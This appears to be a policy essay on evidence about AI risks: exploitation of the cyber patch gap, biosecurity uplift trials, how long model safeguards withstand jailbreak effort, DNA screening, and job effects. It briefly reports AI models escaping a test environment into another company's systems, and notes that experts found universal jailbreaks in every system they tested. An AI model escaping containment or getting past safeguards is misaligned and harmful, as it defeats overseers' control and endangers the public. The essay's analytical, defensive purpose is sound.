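The argument that AI favours attackers is mostly about what happens after a patch exists. An attacker needs only one flaw that works on one careless organisation, while defenders have to repair every serious flaw, check that the repair breaks nothing, and install it on every affected machine. AI helps find flaws and write repairs, but it does little to speed up installation when, for example, a hospital cannot switch off its equipment until the weekend.

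A published patch can help attackers, since it reveals the flaw it fixes. The time between its publication and its arrival on users' computers is the *patch gap*. Epoch AI tested how dangerous this gap has become using Firefox, whose maker publishes fixes to the browser's code before shipping them to users. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, add that a victim would only have had to load a web page. The experiment doesn't show that criminals have done the same, but anyone can download the model, and Firefox has about 200 million users.

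In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that AI is lowering barriers for malicious actors and shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*).

A campaign reported in September 2026 fits the warning. Cosandal and colleagues cite a news report that an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against flaws that the makers of PaperCut, a program for managing printers, had recently disclosed. The attacker first broke in after less than four hours and compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. Organisations that had not yet responded to the disclosure were exposed. One campaign doesn't show how many others failed, but it does show that an attacker with AI agents can break into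 real systems within hours of starting.

Other incidents in 2026 are weaker evidence about the balance between attackers and defenders. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the working systems of another company, Hugging Face. In August Meta also said its AI had hacked another company. No criminal was involved in the OpenAI case, and Woodward and Rogoyski treat it as a failure to contain a model whose safeguards its operators had deliberately reduced. The OpenAI incident fills one gap in the laboratory evidence because Hugging Face's systems were real, but it does not show how the models would fare against an organisation that expected an attack.

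Woodward and Rogoyski think AI's overall effect on the balance between attackers and defenders is more mixed than headlines suggest. The campaigns they reviewed relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. AI let attackers exploit these weaknesses on a larger scale, but did not get them into well-maintained systems. In the 2025 spying campaign, the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, yet only a few of about 30 attempted intrusions succeeded. The operators also had to check the model's results because it invented some. Newer models are better, so this problem may not last.

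The evidence on both sides is easier to reconcile if AI favours defenders in some organisations and attackers in others. Large software makers with early access have gained from AI, while organisations that don't fix known flaws have become easier to attack. A national average could stay the same even if the first group became much safer and the second much less safe.

### Who is in time?

We can now put measured values into the earlier timing condition, that the time to decide plus the lead time must not exceed the buffer. The buffer is the open-weight lag of four to seven months, or about 122 to 213 days. The Glasswing firms needed no time to decide, since they already had the model when Anthropic announced it. Mosk's data on flaws that outsiders reported to these firms imply a typical lead time of about 109 days for a patch. That leaves users about 13 to 104 days to install it.

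If a software maker learned of a flaw on the day of the announcement, users have 13 days to install the patch if the buffer is four months and 104 days if it is seven. An organisation that installs every patch within 13 days is in time for any buffer in that range, while one that needs more than 104 days is too late for all of them. For a flaw found two months after the announcement, users have at most 43 days, and with the shorter buffer the patch comes too late. The partners' access before the announcement adds a few weeks to these figures. A government that noticed the danger only on 7 April and needed two months to tell organisations to patch faster would have helped only with the longer buffer.

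Defenders face a second deadline once a flaw becomes public. Mosk's data cover flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 that attackers are known to have exploited, and include when evidence of an attack first appeared.

| Maker of the software | By the day of disclosure | In the next 90 days | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing firms | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | 44% | 33% | 23% |
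| Other non-Chinese firms | 41% | 25% | 34% |

An organisation that installs patches on the day of disclosure is ahead of the first known attack for 43 to 59 percent of these flaws, compared with only 23 to 34 percent for one that takes 90 days. Fast patching therefore roughly doubles the share of flaws fixed before the first known attack, but it doesn't help with flaws that attackers found first. Defenders can get ahead of those only by finding them earlier, which was the purpose of Glasswing. The figures are approximate, because the first public evidence may come well after the first attack, and a given organisation may not be attacked until after others are.

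AI affects fast and slow patchers differently. If attackers who used to need weeks to exploit a disclosed flaw now needed only hours, an organisation that patches within two weeks would be exposed to many attacks that it used to prevent. One that takes 90 days would see little change, because attackers were already exploiting those flaws before it patched them. It is more at risk from attackers exploiting flaws that they now ignore. They have used only about 2 percent of the flaws in Glasswing firms' products, and if AI made it worthwhile to use 4 percent, an organisation with months of unpatched flaws would be exposed to twice as many attacks.

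Patching faster is also risky, because a faulty update can do as much damage as an intruder. Careful organisations therefore test patches before installing them. In July 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike, now a Glasswing partner, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. That update did not repair a vulnerability, but updates that do can fail in the same way. If each untested patch had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage (an invented figure), a customer that installed 29 patches a month, the average number of flaws per Glasswing firm before the launch, would have a 2.9 percent chance of an outage each month. With 65 patches, the number after the launch, the chance would be 6.3 percent. Makers usually bundle several repairs into one update, so the real increase is probably smaller.

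An outage of this kind results from AI-driven discovery even if no attacker appears, but counts of exploited flaws don't include it. The risk of such outages also affects which emergency measures are sensible. An order to install every update at once would suit an organisation with spare systems and staff who can undo a bad update. A hospital or a water company may do better to patch systems exposed to the internet first, and to disconnect older machines from the network until it has tested the remaining updates. Both kinds of organisation need an inventory of their systems and a rehearsed way of reversing updates, and neither can build these in the 13 days that the shorter buffer allows.

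The biggest gap in the evidence is how long different kinds of organisation take to install patches. Governments are well placed to collect this data, at least for their own agencies and the utilities and hospitals they already regulate. They could then compare patching times with the time attackers need to exploit a flaw after it is disclosed, and count successful break-ins separately for organisations that patch quickly and those that patch slowly. If attackers speed up and break-ins rise mainly at organisations that patch slowly, the remedy is to help those organisations patch faster. If break-ins also rise at organisations that patch within days, faster patching will not be enough, and the case for restricting the release of the most capable models becomes much stronger.

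## What evidence would show whether biosecurity safeguards are working?

A government can judge its cyber defences partly by counting successful attacks, because attackers exploit software flaws every day. Biological attacks are too rare for that, and a single one with a contagious pathogen could be catastrophic. Suppose, for illustration, that the world would suffer one serious biological attack every 50 years on average without AI, and that AI doubles the rate. The chance of five years without an attack would fall only from 90 to 82 percent, so five such years would be very weak evidence that safeguards work.

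Near misses are scarce too, and much of what the public knows about them comes from AI developers. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used its Claude chatbot for biological research that the company found worrying enough to block. A count like this can rise because misuse is growing or because the company is monitoring its users more closely.

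Warning signs are also harder to interpret in biosecurity than in cybersecurity, according to *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* by SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk. An AI system can find a software flaw, write an exploit and run it by itself, whereas a person who wants to cause biological harm must still obtain materials and do laboratory work. SecureBio therefore expects a spectrum of *uplift* (how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with other resources) rather than a clear line between safe and dangerous models.

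Evidence has to come from testing the barriers to a biological attack one at a time. Some are built into the model, such as refusals, filters and the removal of dangerous training data. Others control who may use a model or buy synthetic DNA, and a third group consists of disease surveillance, stockpiles and vaccines. Experts generally recommend combining them. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report with nine strategies aimed at different kinds of attacker. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends a similar mix, from information removal to better disease surveillance.

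Testing each barrier separately can't show how well the barriers work together. If three barriers each stop 80 percent of attempts, and passing one makes it no easier to pass the next, only 0.8 percent of attempts succeed. If anyone able to pass one barrier can pass them all, 20 percent succeed. Each barrier's test result would be the same in both cases.

### How much does AI help a novice?

The easiest way to find out what a model could contribute is to test its knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the leading model scored 43.8 percent, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1 percent. Such knowledge is no longer limited to a few companies' models. On one test of biological knowledge in the *Beam Model Technical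 Report* (2026), GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max all scored between 60 and 61 percent, and at least the first two are open-weight models.

Exam scores can overstate how useful a model is in real work. *LABBench2* (2026) is a more realistic version of an older set of biology tasks. It requires models to write their own answers and often to find the relevant files first. Models were 26 to 46 percent less accurate on it than on the older version, depending on the model.

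SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index is a single score based on several tests of skills such as solving laboratory problems and writing code to operate laboratory machines. The index has risen clearly over successive generations of models, but some new models score below their predecessors because they refuse risky questions. A lower score can therefore mean better safeguards or less ability. Evaluators can tell which only by testing the same model with and without its safeguards, which requires the developer's cooperation.

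Controlled trials provide more relevant evidence because they measure what people can do. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a trial in which non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for a virology task. Those with leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of those with only the internet of writing feasible instructions (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). As a hypothetical example, if 10 percent of people succeeded with the internet alone, about 34 percent would succeed with AI.

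*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also found a large effect. In the study, 57 novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outperformed experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, which suggests that people more practiced at using AI would have gained more from it.

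A larger trial by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights had a more reassuring result. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 people with little training planned imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which participants had used AI. In biology, they rated the AI's instruction as expert-level in 19 percent of the plans made with its help, but these plans were not materially better than plans made with the internet alone. Only the radiological plans were materially better with AI. In response, Amazon added new training and filters, and the model no longer exceeded the limits when the team retested it.

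These results are less contradictory than they look, because Zhang and colleagues scored answers to separate problems, while Gupta and colleagues scored whole plans and set a demanding standard. Under that standard, an improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people planned from scratch and when they revised an existing plan. This reduces false alarms but makes a real effect easier to miss. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are expert guesses about what would have worked.

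Laboratory work is the hardest part to simulate on paper. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance with this work. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site brought 153 people with minimal experience into a laboratory for eight weeks to work on tasks that together model the production of a virus, using a harmless one. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to have only the internet.

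Four participants with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent). Those with AI did progress further, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models did not substantially help novices finish complex laboratory work.

### Uplift not found and uplift ruled out

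The laboratory trial found no significant uplift, but it was too small to rule out uplift that would matter. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of participants to finish the core tasks with the internet and 40 percent with AI. Far fewer finished, which reduced the trial's *statistical power*, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

If AI doubled a novice's odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6 to 12.3 percent, a trial of this size would have only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. If AI tripled the odds, raising the success rate to about 17 percent, the chance of detection would be 73 percent. By the standard formula, a trial needs roughly 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling.

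A government that wants to rule out uplift should decide beforehand how large an effect it could tolerate, then check whether the trial's whole range of plausible results lies below that limit. In one trial of novices, those with AI finished 0.79 times as often as those without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result would reassure a government that could tolerate a threefold increase in success, but would leave the question open for one that could tolerate only a doubling. Either conclusion applies only to similar novices working for eight weeks in an equipped laboratory with 2025 models.

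Those models have since improved, and part of the trial's result may already be out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' AI conversations and notebooks. Before the hands-on work, participants had to work out on a computer which materials to use. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them succeeded in the laboratory, which made inexperience look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination and method that could work, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41 percent instead of 21 percent.

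Many participants failed after getting bad advice from the models. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, those models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. This doesn't show that newer models would produce uplift, since people with the right materials can still fail for other reasons, but it weakens the argument that a lack of practical skill will stop novices however good the advice becomes. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that biosecurity experts rely too heavily on this obstacle.

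Trials of novices also leave out people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with a basic university education in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. The five cases that Anthropic disclosed all involved scientists. A trial could find no uplift among novices even if the greater danger came from a smaller group of people who already had laboratory skills.

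### How much effort do model safeguards withstand?

Uplift trials measure what a model can do for a cooperative user, so they don't show whether its safeguards would stop a malicious one. To test the safeguards, UK AISI's experts look for a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, and record how long they take to find one. When they tested two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes for one and more than seven hours for the other, about 40 times as long.

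This is real progress, and UK AISI links it to extra layers of protection, such as separate systems that monitor conversations as they happen. But its experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. Protection also varied widely between companies and was generally weaker outside biology. More capable models did not reliably have stronger safeguards. The strength of the safeguards seemed to depend mainly on how much effort the developer had put into them.

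The number of hours experts need to break a safeguard is an incomplete measure of the protection it provides. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its own experts, but a novice could also learn of a technique someone else found. The test doesn't measure whether the extracted answers are accurate, whether a novice could use them, or what happens after a breach. A developer that hosts its own model can notice the breach, repair the filter and ban the user, so how long a technique keeps working may matter as much as how long it takes to find.

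Tests of safeguards should count the harmless requests a model refuses as well as the dangerous ones it answers. Otherwise, a model that refused to discuss biology at all would get a perfect score. SecureBio's BioTIER test checks whether a model still declines a dangerous request when the wording changes, and whether it still helps with ordinary biology.

Users of open-weight models can turn filters off, so developers can instead remove dangerous material before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering out biology text that could be used for good or harm. The resulting models knew little about topics used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, but performed no worse on other subjects. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining designed to restore the missing knowledge. AISI, which took part in the research, reports that removing data can make models more than ten times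 as resistant to such retraining as defences added later.

Filtering training data may be less reliable for models that specialise in biology. In October 2026 AISI reported that it was effective for open-weight protein models and largely preserved their other abilities, but that its effects might not survive further training. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards in 95 percent of the leading language models it examined, but in only 1.4 percent of the other biological AI models. Many of these probably need none because they do narrow, harmless work, so the percentage doesn't show how many dangerous models are unprotected.

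A further barrier is *managed access*, which limits the most sensitive abilities to users whose identity and purpose have been checked. SecureBio wants a national standard for this in the United States, where each company now makes its own rules. Evaluators can test whether unverified users get in, but it is harder to know whether those users could find or build another tool instead. AISI has begun to study this by testing whether AI coding agents can re-create published biological tools from limited information. As agents get better at this, managed access to the original tools provides less protection.

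### Precautionary safeguards in 2025

In 2025 developers had to decide on safeguards while this evidence was inconclusive. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, including filters for conversations about biological weapons and better protection against theft of the model. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer clearly rule that out. Zhang and colleagues report that the company's own trials, in which AI notably helped novices, contributed to the decision. They also report that some earlier uplift trials had only eight to ten participants.

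OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it released an agent that could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. It treated the agent as highly capable in biology and activated the corresponding safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

Both companies had made if-then commitments, which would normally start the safeguards once somebody had shown that a model had the capability. In this case, the companies started them because nobody could rule it out. This was sensible, given how little statistical power the early trials had. Waiting for a statistically significant result would have meant releasing several generations of models before anyone could run a large enough trial.

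The low cost of filters also justified early action. In the earlier worked example, which uses invented units, a filter that costs 1 and would prevent half of a loss of 100 is worth having once the probability of danger exceeds 2 percent. A ban on the model that costs 40 and would prevent nearly all of the loss is worth having only if that probability exceeds about 40 percent.

If developers start safeguards whenever they can't rule out a danger, and they can never prove that a model is safe, every later model will need the safeguards too. Governments will then learn nothing new about the danger when a developer activates them. The companies also ran the tests and interpreted the results themselves. A competitor with looser standards could look at the same evidence and release a model without additional protection.

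It is hard to say how much the precautions achieved. The best evidence that layered safeguards help is UK AISI's finding that one model withstood 40 times as much effort as another. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 percent of their participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But only 11 percent of participants used Claude Opus 4, so this result mostly reflects other models.

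### Screening DNA orders

A person who has obtained good advice still needs biological material. In *synthesis screening*, companies that make DNA to order check each order for dangerous sequences and verify that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Screening works whether or not AI helped the customer, so it can protect against models whose own safeguards have failed.

AI can also weaken this barrier. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, researchers from Microsoft and several partners used AI to design altered versions of harmful proteins and found that the DNA screening programs suppliers use missed many of them. Before publishing, the researchers told the suppliers and software makers about the weakness and helped them fix it. The improved programs caught about 97 percent of the altered versions most likely to work like the originals.

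The remaining 3 percent is hard to interpret because the researchers tested the designs only on computers, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. New design tools may also produce proteins that the repaired programs miss, so the 97 percent applies only to the tools of that time. The study did show that researchers can find and fix a flaw in screening before anyone is known to have exploited it. Suppliers already had screening programs, so the researchers only had to improve them.

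Tests of this kind suggest what a government should measure. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. One target is for more than 80 percent of companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to screen both orders and customers. Another is for 90 percent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, with little cost or delay for legitimate customers.

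Both targets are needed because they measure different weaknesses. If 80 percent of companies screened orders and 90 percent of those passed the test, only 72 percent of companies would reliably stop a dangerous order. Even this figure could mislead, because a malicious customer would not choose a supplier at random. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave such a customer unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

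Until recently, screening of synthetic DNA orders was largely voluntary. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, describes the national policy that the US government issued on 5 November 2026. Researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, which must verify their customers' identity and screen their orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027.

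Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubts that NIST will have enough money to implement the policy. Researchers without federal funding are exempt, and the rules for desktop machines cover only new ones. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to cover the remaining customers and notes that suitable legislative text already exists.

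Britain has had screening guidance since October 2024, but it is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding duties for sellers of synthetic DNA as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to follow them to sell to American laboratories. But suppliers with enough customers elsewhere could ignore the rules.

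### Surveillance, stockpiles and vaccines

The last barriers limit the damage once people are ill. Evidence about them is easier to gather than evidence about the other barriers, because natural diseases test them all the time. Even without an attack, health officials can measure how many days pass before a surveillance system notices a new strain of influenza, how quickly laboratories develop a diagnostic test, and how long hospitals can go before they run out of masks.

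Natural outbreaks are an imperfect test of defences against a deliberate attack, because an attacker might release a pathogen in several places at once or choose one for which no treatment exists. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises a 2025 RAND study which concluded that biology currently favours the attacker. A good response to seasonal influenza therefore doesn't prove that a country could cope with a deliberate epidemic, although a poor response is strong evidence that it could not.

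These defences also deteriorate without steady funding. The United States distributed about 85 million high-grade masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and did not replace most of them. Hospitals ran short when COVID-19 arrived in 2020. No emergency had occurred in the meantime to trigger a new purchase. The size of the stockpile, which officials could observe every year, would have been a better trigger.

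The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) calls for investment in AI-supported disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical treatments. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 quotes, considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. This spending is easy to defend under uncertainty because it would save lives in a natural pandemic even if no one misused AI to make a pathogen.

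### The cost to beneficial biology

Other safeguards are harder to justify in advance because they restrict useful research. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), an essay from the University of Virginia, argues that strict limits based on speculation would hamper the development of vaccines and treatments, basic research on infectious disease, and the wider biotechnology industry. Techniques that might help design a dangerous protein also help design medicines. A restriction could therefore lead to more deaths in the next natural epidemic, and nobody could identify the people a missing treatment would have saved.

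Much of the burden of screening comes from false alarms, which are common in any search for something rare. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders, of which ten are dangerous, and its screening catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones but also flags 1 percent of the rest. It stops nine dangerous orders and delays about 1,000 legitimate ones, so more than 99 percent of the orders it flags are false alarms. If it flagged only 0.1 percent of legitimate orders and still caught nine dangerous ones, it would delay only about 100 legitimate orders. Reducing false alarms can be as valuable as catching more dangerous orders, and it makes researchers more willing to cooperate.

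The objection is strongest against limits on whole areas of research or on the release of biological data and models. It is weaker against DNA screening, where the customer usually loses only some time. Hopkins notes that the industry supports legal screening requirements. One reason may be that careful companies lose business when competitors skip the checks. Still, Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who welcomes the American policy, expects it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers. Governments should measure that burden from the beginning, along with how many dangerous orders suppliers catch.

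The essay favors an "if-then" strategy that the US National Academies recommended in 2025, in which evaluators watch for certain kinds of biological data as well as for dangerous models. If researchers assemble good data linking viral sequences to how easily viruses spread, for example, evaluators should check whether AI models can learn to predict transmissibility. If the models can, evaluators should look more closely at the risk of misuse. Most of these triggers start an assessment rather than a restriction, so a false alarm does little harm and beneficial research can continue.

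### Which measures can wait for a trigger?

A measure can wait for a trigger only if it can be put in place within the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability appearing in the best closed models and becoming widely available. In late 2025, UK AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Biosecurity measures take from a few weeks to several years to put in place, so a warning that leaves enough time for some can come far too late for others.

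| Measure | Rough lead time | What can wait for a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on a model that its developer hosts | Weeks | Activation, if tests come before release |
| Removal of dangerous training data | Months, because the developer must train a new model | Nothing, if the model is open-weight and already released |
| Repairs to DNA screening software | Months | The repair, if suppliers already screen |
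| A legal duty to screen | 18 months to four years in the United States | Stricter requirements, if the basic duty exists |
| Surveillance systems and stockpiles | Years | Additional purchases and emergency use |
| A vaccine against a new pathogen | About 11 months for COVID-19 | The design, if factories and trial networks exist |

Politics can delay screening rules for a long time. In October 2023 President Biden ordered officials to develop screening requirements for federally funded research, which were due to take effect in April 2025. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, but it took 18 months. With the 340-day phase-in, the whole process will have taken about four years, six times the longest estimate of the buffer. Even the original 18-month schedule would have been too slow if the government had waited for a dangerous model before starting.

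Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, draw the same contrast with cybersecurity. A few weeks of early access may have been enough for major software companies, but a country cannot build up vaccines, protective equipment and disease surveillance in that time. They also warn that a government without prepared defences may overreact, because a ban would be the only measure it could carry out quickly. Starting slow measures early can therefore protect research as well as the public.

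The buffer may be longer in biology than the lag between models. Someone with access to a capable model still needs time to learn, obtain equipment and repeat failed experiments. After eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, about 95 percent of the novices with AI had not completed the core tasks. But nobody knows how much time this adds, and it adds much less for a trained biologist, so a government would be unwise to count on it when deciding whether to begin a four-year project.

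The best evidence of uplift also takes a long time to collect. Active Site's trial began in late June 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results almost eight months later, in February 2026. A government that ordered a trial like this on the day a new model came out, and waited for publication, would have used up the whole buffer before deciding anything. Medical research has the same problem. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model that was already 21 months old.

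*Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, asks policymakers to consider whether evidence will arrive in time for them to change course. Results from laboratory trials usually arrive too late for decisions about the newest model. These trials are better used to check how well faster tests predict what people can really do. If a certain exam score or result on paper regularly accompanies success in the laboratory, evaluators can use it as a trigger for safety measures on the next model without repeating the whole trial.

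Fast tests will produce more false alarms, so they suit measures that impose little burden and are easy to reverse. A developer can activate filters after a worrying exam score and relax them if later trials are reassuring. Releasing an open-weight model is irreversible, so it calls for stronger evidence of safety beforehand, even if that causes a short delay. Disease surveillance, stockpiles and a basic duty to screen DNA should not wait for any test of an AI model, since no result could arrive early enough to leave time to put them in place.

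## Can policy on jobs wait until the effects appear?

Help for displaced workers seems easier to postpone than a stockpile or a DNA-screening law, because a government can count lost jobs and compensate people afterwards. Sarma and colleagues would therefore let workforce policy wait for observed effects, provided disruption is gradual and the systems for delivering help already exist. They also rate forecasts of AI's effects on jobs and output among the least reliable signals, which is another reason to wait for data.

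The pandemic showed why those systems have to be ready in advance. In March 2020 Congress wanted to replace most of unemployed people's lost wages, but many states' computers could not calculate a different supplement for each person. Congress therefore added a flat $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefit, and many people received more than they had earned at work.

Waiting also works only if the effects appear in figures that officials watch. By late 2026, the effects were hard to see in national statistics but fairly clear in one group of workers.

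### The labour market in late 2026

American unemployment fell from 4.1 percent in October 2026 to 4.0 percent in November. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people that month, while employers cut 6,000 jobs instead of adding the expected 90,000. One economist called the figures "awesomely strong" because hardly anyone was left to hire, while another called them "shockingly weak" because employers were neither hiring nor firing. One month's figures are also weak evidence, since payrolls had fallen by 156,000 in February and risen by 214,000 in March (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*).

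Companies attribute few of their layoffs to AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so that total equals about four days of ordinary layoffs and dismissals. Goldman estimated that AI's net effect as of June, including slower hiring, was a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries.

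The monthly count is also erratic. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, tracks the reasons employers give for planned cuts. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May but only 1,265 in October. In November the number rose to 20,992, or 28 percent of all announced cuts, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on Challenger's figures. Insurers and makers of consumer goods accounted for much of the increase, and some of their plans stretch over years. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. A policy triggered by this count would have started in May, stopped by October and started again in November.

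Total announced job cuts fell by 41 percent in the first 11 months of 2026, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). This is weak evidence that AI is harmless to jobs, because more than half of the decline came from government, where cuts fell by 92 percent after an exceptional 2025. Technology companies announced 16 percent more cuts than the year before.

Workers can also receive a smaller share of income without losing their jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of income in American business outside farming at 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. The share equals real hourly pay divided by output per hour. It probably fell further in 2026, because prices rose faster than hourly wages (3.7 percent against 3 percent) and output per worker kept growing. But the share has been declining since about 2000, so AI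 cannot be the main cause of the long decline.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The clearest sign of an effect comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that used the payroll company ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could take over, then compared workers of different ages in each group.

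They found no widespread job losses. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

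Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Young workers left exposed jobs less often than before. Employment fell most in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their work. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates or the end of remote work would not obviously produce it.

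Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Their own checks support this caution. The table compares the change in young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the change in the least exposed fifth, using firms observed since 2018. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Occupations made comparable by | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | 95% range |
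|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates, the most popular rival explanation, make almost no difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had already argued against it in February, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, and the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. Education is a more serious rival because exposed occupations employ many graduates, so a general slump in graduate hiring would look much like an effect of AI. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, and the remaining estimate is compatible with either no effect or the full original effect.

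This comparison may also remove part of AI's effect, because language models are good at the written knowledge that universities teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which weakens the education explanation but does not rule it out. Two other problems remain. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, although their relative position was back to about its earlier level by November 2022. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which contains few very small firms and an unusually large share of exposed jobs.

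Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) used American résumés and job advertisements to compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not, and found that adopters hired fewer junior staff. But the firms that chose to adopt AI may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 2 percent. They mostly studied people who already had jobs, and their data end in 2024, so their result is compatible with a later fall in entry-level hiring.

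AI probably explains part of the American gap, but nobody yet knows how much. This evidence is enough to justify collecting better data and preparing help for young workers, but it only weakly supports measures that depend on AI being the cause, such as a tax to compensate the people AI displaced.

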